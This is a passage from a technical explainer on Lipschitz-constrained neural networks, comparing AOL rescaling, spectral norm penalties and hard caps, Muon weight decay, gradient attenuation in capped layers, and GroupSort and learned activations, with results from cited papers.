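The starting weights also matter. Prach and Lampert initialize layers with equal input and output sizes to the identity, and other layers to random orthogonal columns, so that the bound is tight from the start. By contrast, in a 512-by-512 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the many small overlaps make rᵢ about 19 times the squared column length. AOL would then give the layer a norm of about 0.46 and shrink a typical input to 0.23 of its length. Because training starts from orthogonal columns, the results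 are better evidence that training keeps the columns nearly orthogonal than that it makes them so.

To see how orthogonal the trained layers were, Prach and Lampert plotted parts of WᵀW, which is the identity when W has orthonormal columns. In a 3-by-3 convolution with 192 channels, most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others very close to 0. Most off-diagonal entries were also near 0 in a 32-channel AOL layer, but not in an ordinary layer in the same position. A few pairs of columns in the AOL layer still overlapped clearly.

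The diagonal entries in these plots are more informative than the off-diagonal ones, because thousands of off-diagonal entries could each look like zero and still add up to a large overlap. The diagonal entry for column i is Mᵢᵢ/rᵢ, which falls below 1 by exactly the share of rᵢ that comes from overlaps. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, every eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The matrix with entries Mᵢⱼ/rᵢ has the same eigenvalues as WᵀW, and the absolute values in each of its rows add up to 1. If every diagonal entry were at least 0.95, the off-diagonal sums would be at most 0.05, so every eigenvalue would be at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and every singular value of W at least about 0.949. The plots do not establish this, since they show only small parts of single layers and a claim about "most"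 entries does not cover all of them. A few overlapping columns are enough for the layer to shrink inputs strongly in some directions.

### The matrix inequality behind the rule

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive AOL and several other methods from one condition. Suppose T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and

PᵀP ⪯ T,

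which means that T − PᵀP has no negative eigenvalues. Dividing each column i of P by √Tᵢᵢ then gives a matrix with a norm of at most 1. For any v of length one, the squared length of the output is wᵀPᵀPw with wᵢ = vᵢ/√Tᵢᵢ. The condition limits this to wᵀTw, which is 1.

Each method corresponds to a choice of T. Spectral normalization sets every diagonal entry to ‖P‖². Orthogonal layers use T = I and require PᵀP = I. AOL sets Tᵢᵢ = rᵢ, so each diagonal entry of T − PᵀP equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A matrix whose diagonal entries are all at least this large is called diagonally dominant, and if it is also symmetric, it has no negative eigenvalues by Gershgorin's theorem.

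Araujo and colleagues also prove that, of all the choices of T that make T − PᵀP diagonally dominant, AOL's brings W closest to orthogonality. Diagonal dominance requires Tᵢᵢ ≥ rᵢ, so AOL uses the smallest entries allowed. The squared singular values of W are the nonzero eigenvalues of

WWᵀ = Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ/Tᵢᵢ,

where pᵢ is column i of P. Raising any Tᵢᵢ can only lower these eigenvalues, so AOL's choice makes every singular value as large as diagonal dominance permits. None can exceed 1, so this also brings them as close to 1 as possible. (The published proof takes a different route for one of its two distance measures. It claims that every entry of I − WᵀW grows in size with T, which is false off the diagonal, but the theorem is still correct.)

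Diagonal dominance is stricter than the inequality PᵀP ⪯ T, and Araujo and colleagues warn that it may be too conservative. For the three columns at 120 degrees, diagonal dominance requires entries of 2, but entries of 1.5 already satisfy the inequality and give singular values of 1 instead of 0.87. Finding the best T under the weaker condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that would take too long to solve for large layers.

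### Tighter versions

One way to loosen the rule is to give each column a learned positive weight qᵢ and set

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The guarantee holds for any positive weights, and setting them all equal gives AOL. Araujo and colleagues use this T in a residual layer, x − 2PT⁻¹ReLU(Pᵀx + b), whose Lipschitz constant is also at most 1.

Their first implementation broke the guarantee because it added 0.000001 to qᵢ in the denominator, to avoid division by zero, but not to the matching weight in the numerator. This made Tᵢᵢ too small, and the error could be large where qᵢ was tiny. Other researchers found the mistake, and correcting it lowered the certified accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 1 from 27.3 to 21.5 per cent. Adding the constant in both places would have kept the guarantee, since that only makes each weight slightly larger.

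Delattre and colleagues tighten the rule by squaring M before summing its rows. If M² ⪯ T, then M ⪯ √T, because taking square roots preserves the order of positive semidefinite matrices. Each column can therefore be divided by the fourth root of the corresponding row sum of M². Each further squaring doubles the degree of the root. For the columns at 120 degrees, one squaring raises the norm from 0.87 to 0.93, and a second raises it to 0.96. For P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), one squaring gives singular values of 0.998 and 0.40. The larger is just below the cap, which AOL reaches exactly for this matrix. The smaller lies between the 0.41 that AOL gives and the 0.38 from dividing by the norm.

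With many squarings, the divisors become nearly equal and the method approaches spectral normalization, but the norm of the result never exceeds 1. More squarings therefore give a tighter cap but less of AOL's separate treatment of each column. *Orthogonium* (2026) presents a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, including an AOL convolution with a tighter normalization than the original.

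## Choosing between a penalty and a hard cap

With a penalty, unlike a cap, a layer's final norm depends on how strongly the classification loss pushes it up, so the norm can be known only by measuring it after training.

### Where a penalty settles

Suppose the classification loss falls at a rate g as a singular value σ grows, so that it pulls σ up with force g. A penalty of (λ/2)σ² pulls it down with force λσ. The two balance at

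σ = g/λ.

If g is 0.011 and λ is 0.01, σ settles at 1.1. If different data doubled g, σ would settle at 2.2 under the same penalty. σ can also settle slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 700 steps to halve its distance from its final value.

In practice, g also changes with σ. For example, a two-class classifier with a single weight σ, trained with cross-entropy on correctly classified inputs of size m, has loss log(1 + e^(−mσ)). The upward force on σ is then g = m/(1 + e^(mσ)), which shrinks as σ grows. The table shows where σ settles.

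| λ | Inputs of size 1 | Inputs of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 3.22 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.32 |

Increasing the penalty coefficient λ a hundredfold reduces the norm by only a factor of about three, and the same λ gives different norms for inputs of different scales.

The spectral norm penalty directly shrinks only the largest singular value. When several values tie for largest, they share this shrinking effect, and each settles at the sum of their upward forces divided by λ. If a single value with an upward force of 0.011 settles at 1.1, ten tied values with that force would each settle at 11, assuming the forces stayed the same.

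If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 1.1 instead of 1, the product bound grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, and every certified radius shrinks by the same factor for a given margin. A radius of 0.28 becomes 0.11.

Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty uses the sum of the layers' norms, while the Lipschitz bound is their product. The sum still limits the product, because if the squared norms of d layers add up to S, the product of the norms is at most (S/d)^(d/2), with equality when all the norms are the same. But S depends on training, so this gives no bound in advance either.

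### When a penalty and a cap have the same solutions

Training with a cap means minimizing the loss while keeping every layer's norm at or below a limit c. Suppose that at the solution, layer k is at the limit and increasing its norm would reduce the loss at rate gₖ. A penalty that increases with the norm at rate λₖc at that point would balance this reduction if λₖ = gₖ/c. This coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, and it is zero for a layer that stays below its limit. With these coefficients, one per layer, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero at the capped solution.

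Conversely, suppose some weights minimize the penalized loss and their layers have norms s₁, s₂ and so on. The same weights then minimize the plain loss when each layer's norm is capped at its current value. Any other weights within those caps have a penalty that is no larger, so if their plain loss were lower, their penalized loss would be below the minimum.

Every minimum of the penalized loss therefore also solves some capped problem. The converse holds if the loss is convex in the weights, but a neural network's loss generally is not. Without convexity, a point where the penalized loss has zero gradient may not be a minimum, as a two-layer network illustrates.

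Suppose two layers have norms σ₁ and σ₂, and the margin is proportional to σ₁σ₂. The hinge loss decreases linearly until the margin reaches a target, so up to that point it falls by some amount g for each unit of σ₁σ₂. If the target is out of reach under a cap of 1, both norms go to 1 and the Lagrange multiplier for each cap is g. With a penalty of weight λ instead of a cap, and equal norms σ, the total is a constant plus (λ − g)σ² until the margin reaches the target. If λ is greater than g, the minimum is at σ = 0 and the network collapses. If λ is less than g, the norms grow until the margin reaches the target. If λ equals g, every σ up to that point gives the same total, so setting λ to the exact multiplier does not force the norms to 1.

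Even where a suitable λ exists, one cannot calculate it beforehand, because it depends on the gradient of the loss at the capped solution, and finding that solution means solving the capped problem first. The suitable λ also varies between layers, while Yoshida and Miyato's penalty uses one λ for all of them. A training program could raise a layer's λ whenever its norm exceeded the limit and lower it otherwise, but the norm could still be above the limit when training stopped.

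Like a penalty, a hard cap requires choosing a number, but this number directly limits the layer's norm. Gouk and colleagues tuned it for accuracy. For certification, one can set it to 1 in a ReLU network and tune the scale of the loss instead, since changing all the caps has the same effect as rescaling the scores.

### Dividing by the measured norms after training

Dividing each weight matrix of a penalized network by its measured norm does not improve the certified radii. In a plain chain of ReLU layers without biases, the division only multiplies the output scores by a positive constant, because ReLU(ax) = a · ReLU(x) for any positive a. The predictions and certified radii stay the same.

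The division is also unnecessary, because the product of the measured norms gives a valid certificate for the original network as long as each measurement is an upper bound on the actual norm.

Rescaling the weights requires rescaling the biases too. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x − 1) and we divide only the weight by 2, giving ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0.8, the original unit outputs 0.6 and the altered one outputs zero, so the function has changed by more than a constant factor. Dividing the bias by 2 as well gives ReLU(x − 0.5), which outputs 0.3, half the original. In a deeper network, each layer's bias must be divided by the product of the norms of all layers up to and including that one.

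Branches cause a similar problem, because dividing only the weights inside φ changes the balance between the two terms of a residual block x + φ(x). For example, if φ(x) = −2x, the block outputs −x. Dividing the weight by its norm of 2 turns φ(x) into −x, and the block outputs zero for every input. Dividing both branches by the same number avoids this. With the block's Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3, the result is −x/3, which only rescales the original output.

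Even if training caps every matrix at 1, a network with branches can have a larger Lipschitz constant, because the constants of added branches add up. Luo and colleagues prove that when a network places the outputs of two branches side by side instead, the squares of the constants add, so two branches with a constant of 1 have a joint limit of √2. Dividing the weights around activations such as tanh and GELU changes the function even without biases or branches, because scale factors do not pass through these activations as they do through ReLU.

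### Cost and effect on optimization

A spectral norm penalty and spectral normalization need the same estimate of the norm, so one round of power iteration takes the same compute for both. The penalty can use a rough estimate throughout training, because the certificate uses only the final measurement. Spectral normalization needs a more accurate estimate at each step, since its cap is only as reliable as that estimate.

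Brau and colleagues note that a constraint built into the network runs on every forward pass, and that training has to compute gradients through it on every backward pass. Projection runs once after each update and needs no gradients, so it can save time if a program processes several batches before each update.

Gouk and colleagues compared the penalty and the cap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the cap gave higher test accuracy in all six comparisons. With VGG19, the gap was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and in the other four comparisons it was below 0.8 points. These results do not isolate the effect of a hard limit, because the penalty used the norm of the reshaped kernel and the cap used the norm of the convolution itself.

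Projection can also interfere with the optimizer. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, it leads to singular values of 1 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. At a learning rate of α, each step and division change the second value b to

(b + α)/(1 + 2α).

This moves b closer to 0.5 by a factor of 1 + 2α at any learning rate. With a smaller α, b still approaches the wrong answer, but more slowly.

A penalty on the largest value avoids this problem, but λ still has to be tuned. The loss pulls the two values up with forces of 2 and 1, and with the penalty both end up at 3/λ. Their ratio is therefore right for any λ, but they are the right size only when λ = 3.

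Li and colleagues mention only in passing that division in the forward pass worked better in practice than projection, so this is weaker evidence than the counterexample. They also found that training with this division could become unstable at high learning rates when they used the networks to estimate the distance between two sets of images.

### How the optimizer can turn weight decay into a cap

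The choice of optimizer can remove some of these differences. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared seven ways of controlling weight norms under AdamW, a standard optimizer for transformers, and under Muon. Muon makes all the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the spectral norm of an update is at most the learning rate η.

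With Muon, ordinary weight decay sets a limit that one can calculate in advance. Each step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update with a norm of at most η, so

new norm ≤ (1 − ηλ) · old norm + η.

If the old norm is at most 1/λ, so is the new one. For example, λ = 0.1 keeps the norm at or below 10. In the earlier balance, Muon limits the upward force g to 1, so g/λ cannot exceed 1/λ. This guarantee requires the norm of each update to be at most η. In their largest experiments, Newhouse and colleagues allowed for updates up to 20 per cent larger than η, because Muon makes the singular values only approximately equal. That would raise the limit on the weight norm to 1.2/λ.

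AdamW gives no comparable guarantee because it roughly limits the size of each entry in the update but not the update's spectral norm. For example, a 256-by-256 update whose entries all equal η has a spectral norm of 256η.

Newhouse and colleagues also designed a soft cap for Muon that shrinks large singular values and barely changes small ones. After each update, it applies two formulas to every singular value in turn:

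x → x − αx³, then x → x + αx³.

The second step nearly restores small singular values but not large ones. At α = 0.1, the two steps together reduce a value of 1 to 0.973 but shrink a value of 0.2 by only 0.005 per cent. Both steps need only matrix products. The method uses the smallest α that offsets the largest possible growth in one update. With a cap of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, a singular value can grow to 1.01, and an α of about 0.058 brings it back to 1.

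Despite its name, the soft cap is therefore a hard cap in the sense used here, provided the weights start within the limit and the updates have a known maximum norm. Newhouse and colleagues prove this for Muon but don't claim it for AdamW. Another of their methods, the spectral hammer, resets only the largest singular value to the limit after each update. It was the most competitive of the methods used with AdamW, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within the limit, because several singular values can rise above it in one step.

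In experiments with about 1,600 small dense networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text, weight decay and spectral normalization both reached a lower validation loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. The result for spectral normalization agrees with Li and colleagues' analysis, which recommends updates with equal singular values.

In the Muon runs on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization, the soft cap and clipping came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy, with a lower Lipschitz bound. The spectral norm penalty, orthogonalization and the spectral hammer came within four points. Each setting used a single random seed, so small differences between the three best methods mean little.

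### Accuracy at each Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues' bounds are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones because they are based on the root mean square of a vector's entries, which is the vector's Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has a bound of 15.2 in this measure. It maps 3,072 input values to 10 scores, so its Euclidean bound is 15.2 × √(10/3,072), or about 0.87.

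A second network, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,619, or about 435 in Euclidean terms. Both this network and the one trained with Muon and the soft cap classified about 45 per cent of clean images correctly, but the capped network remained more accurate as the attacks grew stronger. The two networks differed in both optimizer and constraint, and the comparison measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

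For transformers, they limited the length of the network's input vectors and removed layer normalization, so the weight norms limit how long the vectors can become in every later layer. With vector length limited, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average that gives each block's output a weight of 1/24, since the largest model has 24 residual connections.

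On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60 per cent of the characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The next table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. LipsFormer, an earlier transformer design, normalizes the weights only at the start of training.

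| Constraint on the weights | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard transformer | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| None, modified transformer | None | Training diverged | – |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Normalization, limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Clipping, limit 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap, limit 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Normalization, limit 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
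| Normalization, limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the standard transformer's accuracy, but it needed four times as much training text and its bound is useless for certification. The caps were still valuable for stability, because the modified transformer could not train without them.

The bound grows so quickly mainly because of attention. At a limit of 8, a block of two dense layers has a Lipschitz constant of up to 64. Taking a weighted average of the block's output and its unchanged input reduces this to 23/24 + 64/24, or about 3.6, so twelve such blocks multiply the bound by about five million. Attention increases the bound even more because its constant depends on the product of two vector lengths, and the limits on those lengths also grow from layer to layer. With a limit of 1, the lengths cannot grow, so that model's bound stays near 10.

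Even that bound needs correction. Newhouse and colleagues divide GELU by its largest slope, 1.1289, to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their formula for the dense blocks divides by 1.1289 again. Removing the second division raises the bound from 10 to about 10.6. Their spectral normalization also used only two power iterations, and the weight norms exceeded the limit by about 10 per cent. A valid bound would therefore have to use norms measured after training, as with a penalty.

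### Which method suits which aim

Orthogonal layers are the main alternative when certified accuracy is the only goal, but a less strict method may be enough for other aims. *LipNeXt* (Hu et al., 2026) reports improvements in certified accuracy of up to 8 per cent at a radius of 1 over earlier Lipschitz models, and scales the approach to billions of parameters. Its optimizer keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every step, as Brau and colleagues explain.

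| Aim | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy on new data | Penalty, or a cap with a tuned limit | Validation accuracy |
| Stable training of image generators | Spectral normalization with one round of power iteration | Image quality; the exact norm matters less |
| Learning a long sequence of tasks | Parseval regularization | Whether the network still learns new tasks |
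| A bound known before training | AOL, or division by a proven upper bound on the norm | Branches, batch normalization and the final layer |
| A bound known before training, with Muon | Weight decay or the soft cap | The largest possible norm of an update |
| Certifying a network trained with a penalty | Product of the measured norms | That every measurement is an upper bound |
| Highest certified accuracy | Orthogonal layers | Training time and how closely the layers meet the constraint |

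## Why capped layers shrink gradients

Spectral normalization and orthogonal layers give the same product bound but differ in the singular values other than the largest. Those values determine how much the gradient shrinks in the backward pass from the loss to the first layer.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output. The gradient with respect to its input is Wᵀg. W and its transpose have the same singular values, so

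‖Wᵀg‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖g‖ ≤ ‖g‖

whenever the norm is at most 1. ReLU multiplies each entry of the gradient by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it is not, so it cannot lengthen the gradient either. In a plain chain of such layers, the gradient can only keep its length or lose some of it. Li and colleagues call the loss gradient norm attenuation.

### The average loss per layer

How much length a layer removes depends on the direction of g. The part of g along the output direction uᵢ comes back multiplied by σᵢ, so

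‖Wᵀg‖² = σ₁²(u₁ᵀg)² + σ₂²(u₂ᵀg)² + …

Suppose W is an n-by-n matrix and g is a unit vector with a uniformly random direction. Each (uᵢᵀg)² then averages 1/n, because the n squares add up to one and all have the same average. The expected squared length of the returned gradient is therefore the mean of the squared singular values.

In the earlier example, dividing by the norm left singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.125. Their mean square is 0.36, so a random gradient keeps about 60 per cent of its length. Clipping left values of 1, 1 and 0.5, which have a mean square of 0.75, so the gradient keeps about 87 per cent.

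Training commonly starts with weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. In a large n × n matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/n, each column has an expected squared length of 1. The squared singular values sum to the total of the squared column lengths, which is about n, so their mean is about 1. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the largest singular value is close to 2. Dividing the matrix by this value reduces the mean square to about 1/4, so a gradient loses about half its length at each layer. After ten layers, about 1/1,000 of the length remains.

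ReLU shrinks the gradient further. If it switches off half the units at random, it halves the gradient's expected squared length, so each layer now multiplies that squared length by 1/8. After ten layers, the gradient's length is 8⁻⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, of the original.

| Weights and activation | Length kept per layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian divided by its norm, no activation | 0.50 | 0.00098 |
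| Gaussian divided by its norm, half the ReLU units off | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Orthogonal, half the ReLU units off | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| Orthogonal, activation that preserves length | 1 | 1 |

Larger starting weights do not help. Ordinary ReLU networks often start with weights of variance 2/n to compensate for inactive units, but spectral normalization divides out the added scale.

Unlike random vectors, the gradients of a real loss may favour the directions that a layer stretches most. This helps only a little at the start of training. For a chain of ten Gaussian layers without activations, the theory of random matrix products gives a spectral norm of about 1/190, so even a gradient in the most favourable direction loses more than 99 per cent of its length. Training can raise the smaller singular values, since a cap of 1 allows all of them to equal 1. Anil and colleagues found that this rarely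 happens in practice, and in Li and colleagues' convolutional classifier many of the values moved towards zero instead.

### What the optimizer can rescale

Small gradients slow training only if the optimizer takes correspondingly small steps. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by 1/1,000 barely changes Adam's steps. Plain gradient descent needs a higher learning rate, and probably a different one for each layer, because the first layers receive much smaller gradients than the last.

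The gradient of a score with respect to the image passes back through the same layers, and no optimizer setting can rescale it because it is the slope of the function that the network computes. In the ten-layer Gaussian example, a change of length 1 in the input moves the output by at most 1/190, although the product bound allows 1. Multiplying the scores by 190 would restore the slope but leave the certified radii unchanged, as any rescaling of the scores does. Increasing the radii requires different weights or a different activation.

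Capping the norm removes no function that orthogonal layers of the same shape could compute, so different weights are always available in principle, but training may fail to find the right ones. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, fitted the line y = 50x with spectrally normalized networks. The error reached zero only when the Lipschitz bound was about 100, twice the slope of the line. A capped ReLU network can represent this line exactly with a bound of 50 if its units stay active over the whole input range, so training alone can produce such a gap.

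### A capped ReLU network with full slope is linear

ReLU imposes a further limit that no choice of weights removes. Anil and colleagues consider a plain chain of layers with a single output, in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. The activation acts on each unit separately, is monotonic and has a slope of at most 1, as with ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Their first theorem shows that if the gradient of such a network with respect to its input has length one almost everywhere (everywhere except on a set of zero volume), the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

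The proof follows the gradient backwards. It starts as the last layer's single row of weights, w, which has length at most 1. The activation before that layer multiplies each entry wᵢ by the slope dᵢ of unit i, which lies between 0 and 1 for an increasing activation, and the earlier layers cannot lengthen the result. Since the gradient reaches the input with length one, no step can have shortened it. The vectors with entries wᵢ and dᵢwᵢ therefore both have length one, and subtracting their squared lengths gives

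Σ (1 − dᵢ²)wᵢ² = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so each must be zero. Every unit with a nonzero weight then has slope 1 at almost every input, so its activation only adds a constant. The last two weight matrices therefore merge into one linear layer. Repeating the argument for each earlier layer reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so by this theorem no capped ReLU chain can compute it. An uncapped network can compute it with two units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and each layer has norm √2. Dividing each layer by its norm gives |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|.

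The same limit affects certification. Suppose the sign of a single score separates two classes. The ideal score is the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary, because it certifies every input up to the closest point where the class changes. This score has slope 1 almost everywhere, so a capped ReLU chain can compute it exactly only when the boundary is flat. If the boundary is curved, the chain's slope must fall below 1 somewhere, which reduces the certified radius for some inputs by an amount the theorem does not specify.

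### Setting every singular value to one

The second theorem again assumes capped weights and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, but it allows other activations. It states that one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function.

Suppose a layer has a singular value below one, with output direction u. If the gradient at the layer's output had any component along u, the layer would shorten the gradient, which the assumption rules out. Small movements along u therefore don't change the network's output. Raising the singular value moves the layer's output only along u, so, according to the proof, it can be raised to one without changing the network's output.

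That last step can fail, because a large movement along u may reach a region where the gradient points elsewhere. Take two inputs, two hidden units with the absolute value as their activation, and the weights

first layer: rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0); last layer: (0.8, 0.6).

The network computes 0.8 · |0.8x₁| + 0.6 · |0.6x₁| = |x₁|, which has slope 1 almost everywhere. The first matrix has singular values 1 and 0. Setting the 0 to 1 gives the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and changes the output at the input (0, 1) from 0 to 0.96. No other orthogonal first matrix computes |x₁| with this last layer, because the output would be zero only at the origin, while |x₁| is zero wherever x₁ = 0. Changing both layers can keep the function and make every singular value 1, for example with the identity as the first matrix and (1, 0) as the last layer. However, the published proof changes one matrix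 at a time and does not cover changing both together.

The first half of the argument is sound, and only that half matters for choosing a layer. In a network that reaches the maximum slope its capped layers allow, the gradient passes only through directions whose singular value is one.

### GroupSort and MaxMin

Orthogonal weights preserve a gradient's length, but ReLU can still shrink it. Anil and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it turns (3, −1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, 2, 5). Because GroupSort only reorders its inputs, the backward pass only reorders the gradient's entries, which preserves its length. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed it earlier under another name. FullSort treats the whole layer as one group.

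The first theorem does not apply to GroupSort, because each output depends on several units. For example, a network with MaxMin can compute |x|. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and the slope has absolute value 1 on both sides of zero.

GroupSort is one of several activations that avoid the limit. Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) prove in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* that capped networks can represent the same functions on any bounded region whether they use GroupSort, the absolute value, a Householder activation or parametric ReLU. The Householder activation reflects pairs of values across a learned line, and parametric ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned number between −1 and 1. Capped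 networks with ordinary ReLU can represent only some of the functions that these four activations allow.

Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region, but they limit the rows of each weight matrix instead of its spectral norm. Each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1. The proof combines two networks into one that computes the larger or smaller of their outputs, which requires stacking their first matrices on top of each other. The stacked matrix still meets the row limit, but its spectral norm can rise from 1 to √2, so the argument fails for spectral norm caps. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they had not found a function that such networks failed to approximate.

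*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) gives bounds on how large these networks need to be under the same row constraints. On the real line, a function made of m straight pieces with slopes of at most 1 needs no more than 3m² + m − 1 units. For a general function of d inputs between 0 and 1 and an error of ε, the bound on the number of units grows as (2√d/ε) to the power d². With two inputs and an error of 0.1, that expression is 640,000. For images, it is far too large to guide network design.

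### How much slope trained networks use

Most of the experiments measure slope through the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into another. It equals the largest difference in average output between the two distributions that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce. Apart from sampling error, a capped network trained to increase that difference underestimates the distance, and the estimate rises as the network makes better use of its permitted slope.

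Anil and colleagues first chose pairs of distributions at a distance of exactly 1, for which the best function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere. The table shows the distances estimated with capped networks.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
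| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More depth helped ReLU only slightly. FullSort was best on cones, but it is often harder to train than MaxMin. On MNIST with orthonormal weights, FullSort had a test error of 2.06 per cent, compared with 1.25 per cent for MaxMin.

Anil and colleagues then used the same cones to compare spectral normalization with Björck orthonormalization, in networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. The orthonormal networks learned in fewer steps and reached better estimates, and their advantage grew with the number of inputs. Both methods were trained with Adam, with the learning rate tuned separately to 0.01 for Björck and 0.0033 for spectral normalization. Uniformly small gradients can hardly explain the difference, since Adam corrects for them. A lack of expressive power cannot explain it either, because the spectrally normalized networks could have had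 orthonormal weights, but training did not find them.

They only plotted the results on the cones, but they give numbers for a second task, estimating the distance between real and generated images, where larger values are better. The networks had three layers of 720 units.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalization | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalization | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
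| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, the weights and the activation matter about equally. Changing from spectral normalization to Björck raises the estimate by 59 per cent with MaxMin, and changing from ReLU to MaxMin raises it by 54 per cent with Björck. In Li and colleagues' convolutional networks, the activation made little difference unless the weights also preserved length. With spectral normalization, MaxMin scored 7.39 on generated STL-10 images and ReLU scored 7.06, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. With orthogonal convolutions, MaxMin scored 9.91 and ReLU scored 8.28.

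Performance on these tasks depends directly on slope, which may not be true of ordinary classification. When Anil and colleagues trained networks with layers of 1,024 units to classify MNIST digits, spectral normalization and Björck gave the same test error with ReLU, 1.54 per cent, and almost the same with MaxMin, 1.26 and 1.25 per cent. They tried overall Lipschitz constants from 0.1 to 100 for both methods, and a larger constant can make up for lost slope when no certificate is needed. Without a strict cap, MaxMin has no clear advantage over ReLU. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 94.57 per cent accuracy with MaxMin and 95.29 per cent with ReLU.

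### ReLU units that stay active

The first theorem suggests that a capped ReLU network can gain slope by keeping its units active, but that this makes it behave more like a linear function. Anil and colleagues looked for this effect in MNIST classifiers. In a network without a cap, almost no unit was active on more than 40 per cent of the training images. The more tightly they limited the Lipschitz constant, the more often units were active. In the most extreme case, about 10 per cent of units were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

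Even with orthonormal weights, the ReLU networks did not reach the permitted Lipschitz constant of 10. The largest Jacobian norm on the training images was about 8, and the singular values ranged from 4 to 8. In the GroupSort network, which also had orthonormal weights, the singular values ranged from 9 to 10, so the activation accounts for the difference.

### Learned activations under both constraints

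Ducotterd and colleagues make the activation function learnable. Each unit has its own piecewise linear function, stored as a list of values at evenly spaced points. They keep every slope between −1 and 1 by limiting the difference between neighbouring values, and a penalty on changes of slope removes unnecessary bends.

They tested these activations with spectral normalization and with orthonormal weights on three one-dimensional curves. The first has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, the second alternates between slopes of size 1 and flat stretches, and the third is the fast wave sin(7πx)/(7π). They tuned the network size for each activation and trained every network 25 times. The learned activations had the lowest median error on all three curves under both constraints. The networks that used them had four layers of ten units, while the ReLU networks had ten layers of 50 units. With spectral normalization,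 training on the fast wave often got stuck at a poor fit when the activation was the absolute value, parametric ReLU or Householder.

The advantage over GroupSort mostly disappeared on larger problems, which they tested only with orthonormal weights. The next table gives their estimates of the distance between real and generated MNIST digits.

| Activation | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
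| ReLU | 0.727 | 0.881 | 0.960 |
| GroupSort | 1.189 | 1.369 | 1.436 |
| Learned | 1.190 | 1.373 | 1.439 |

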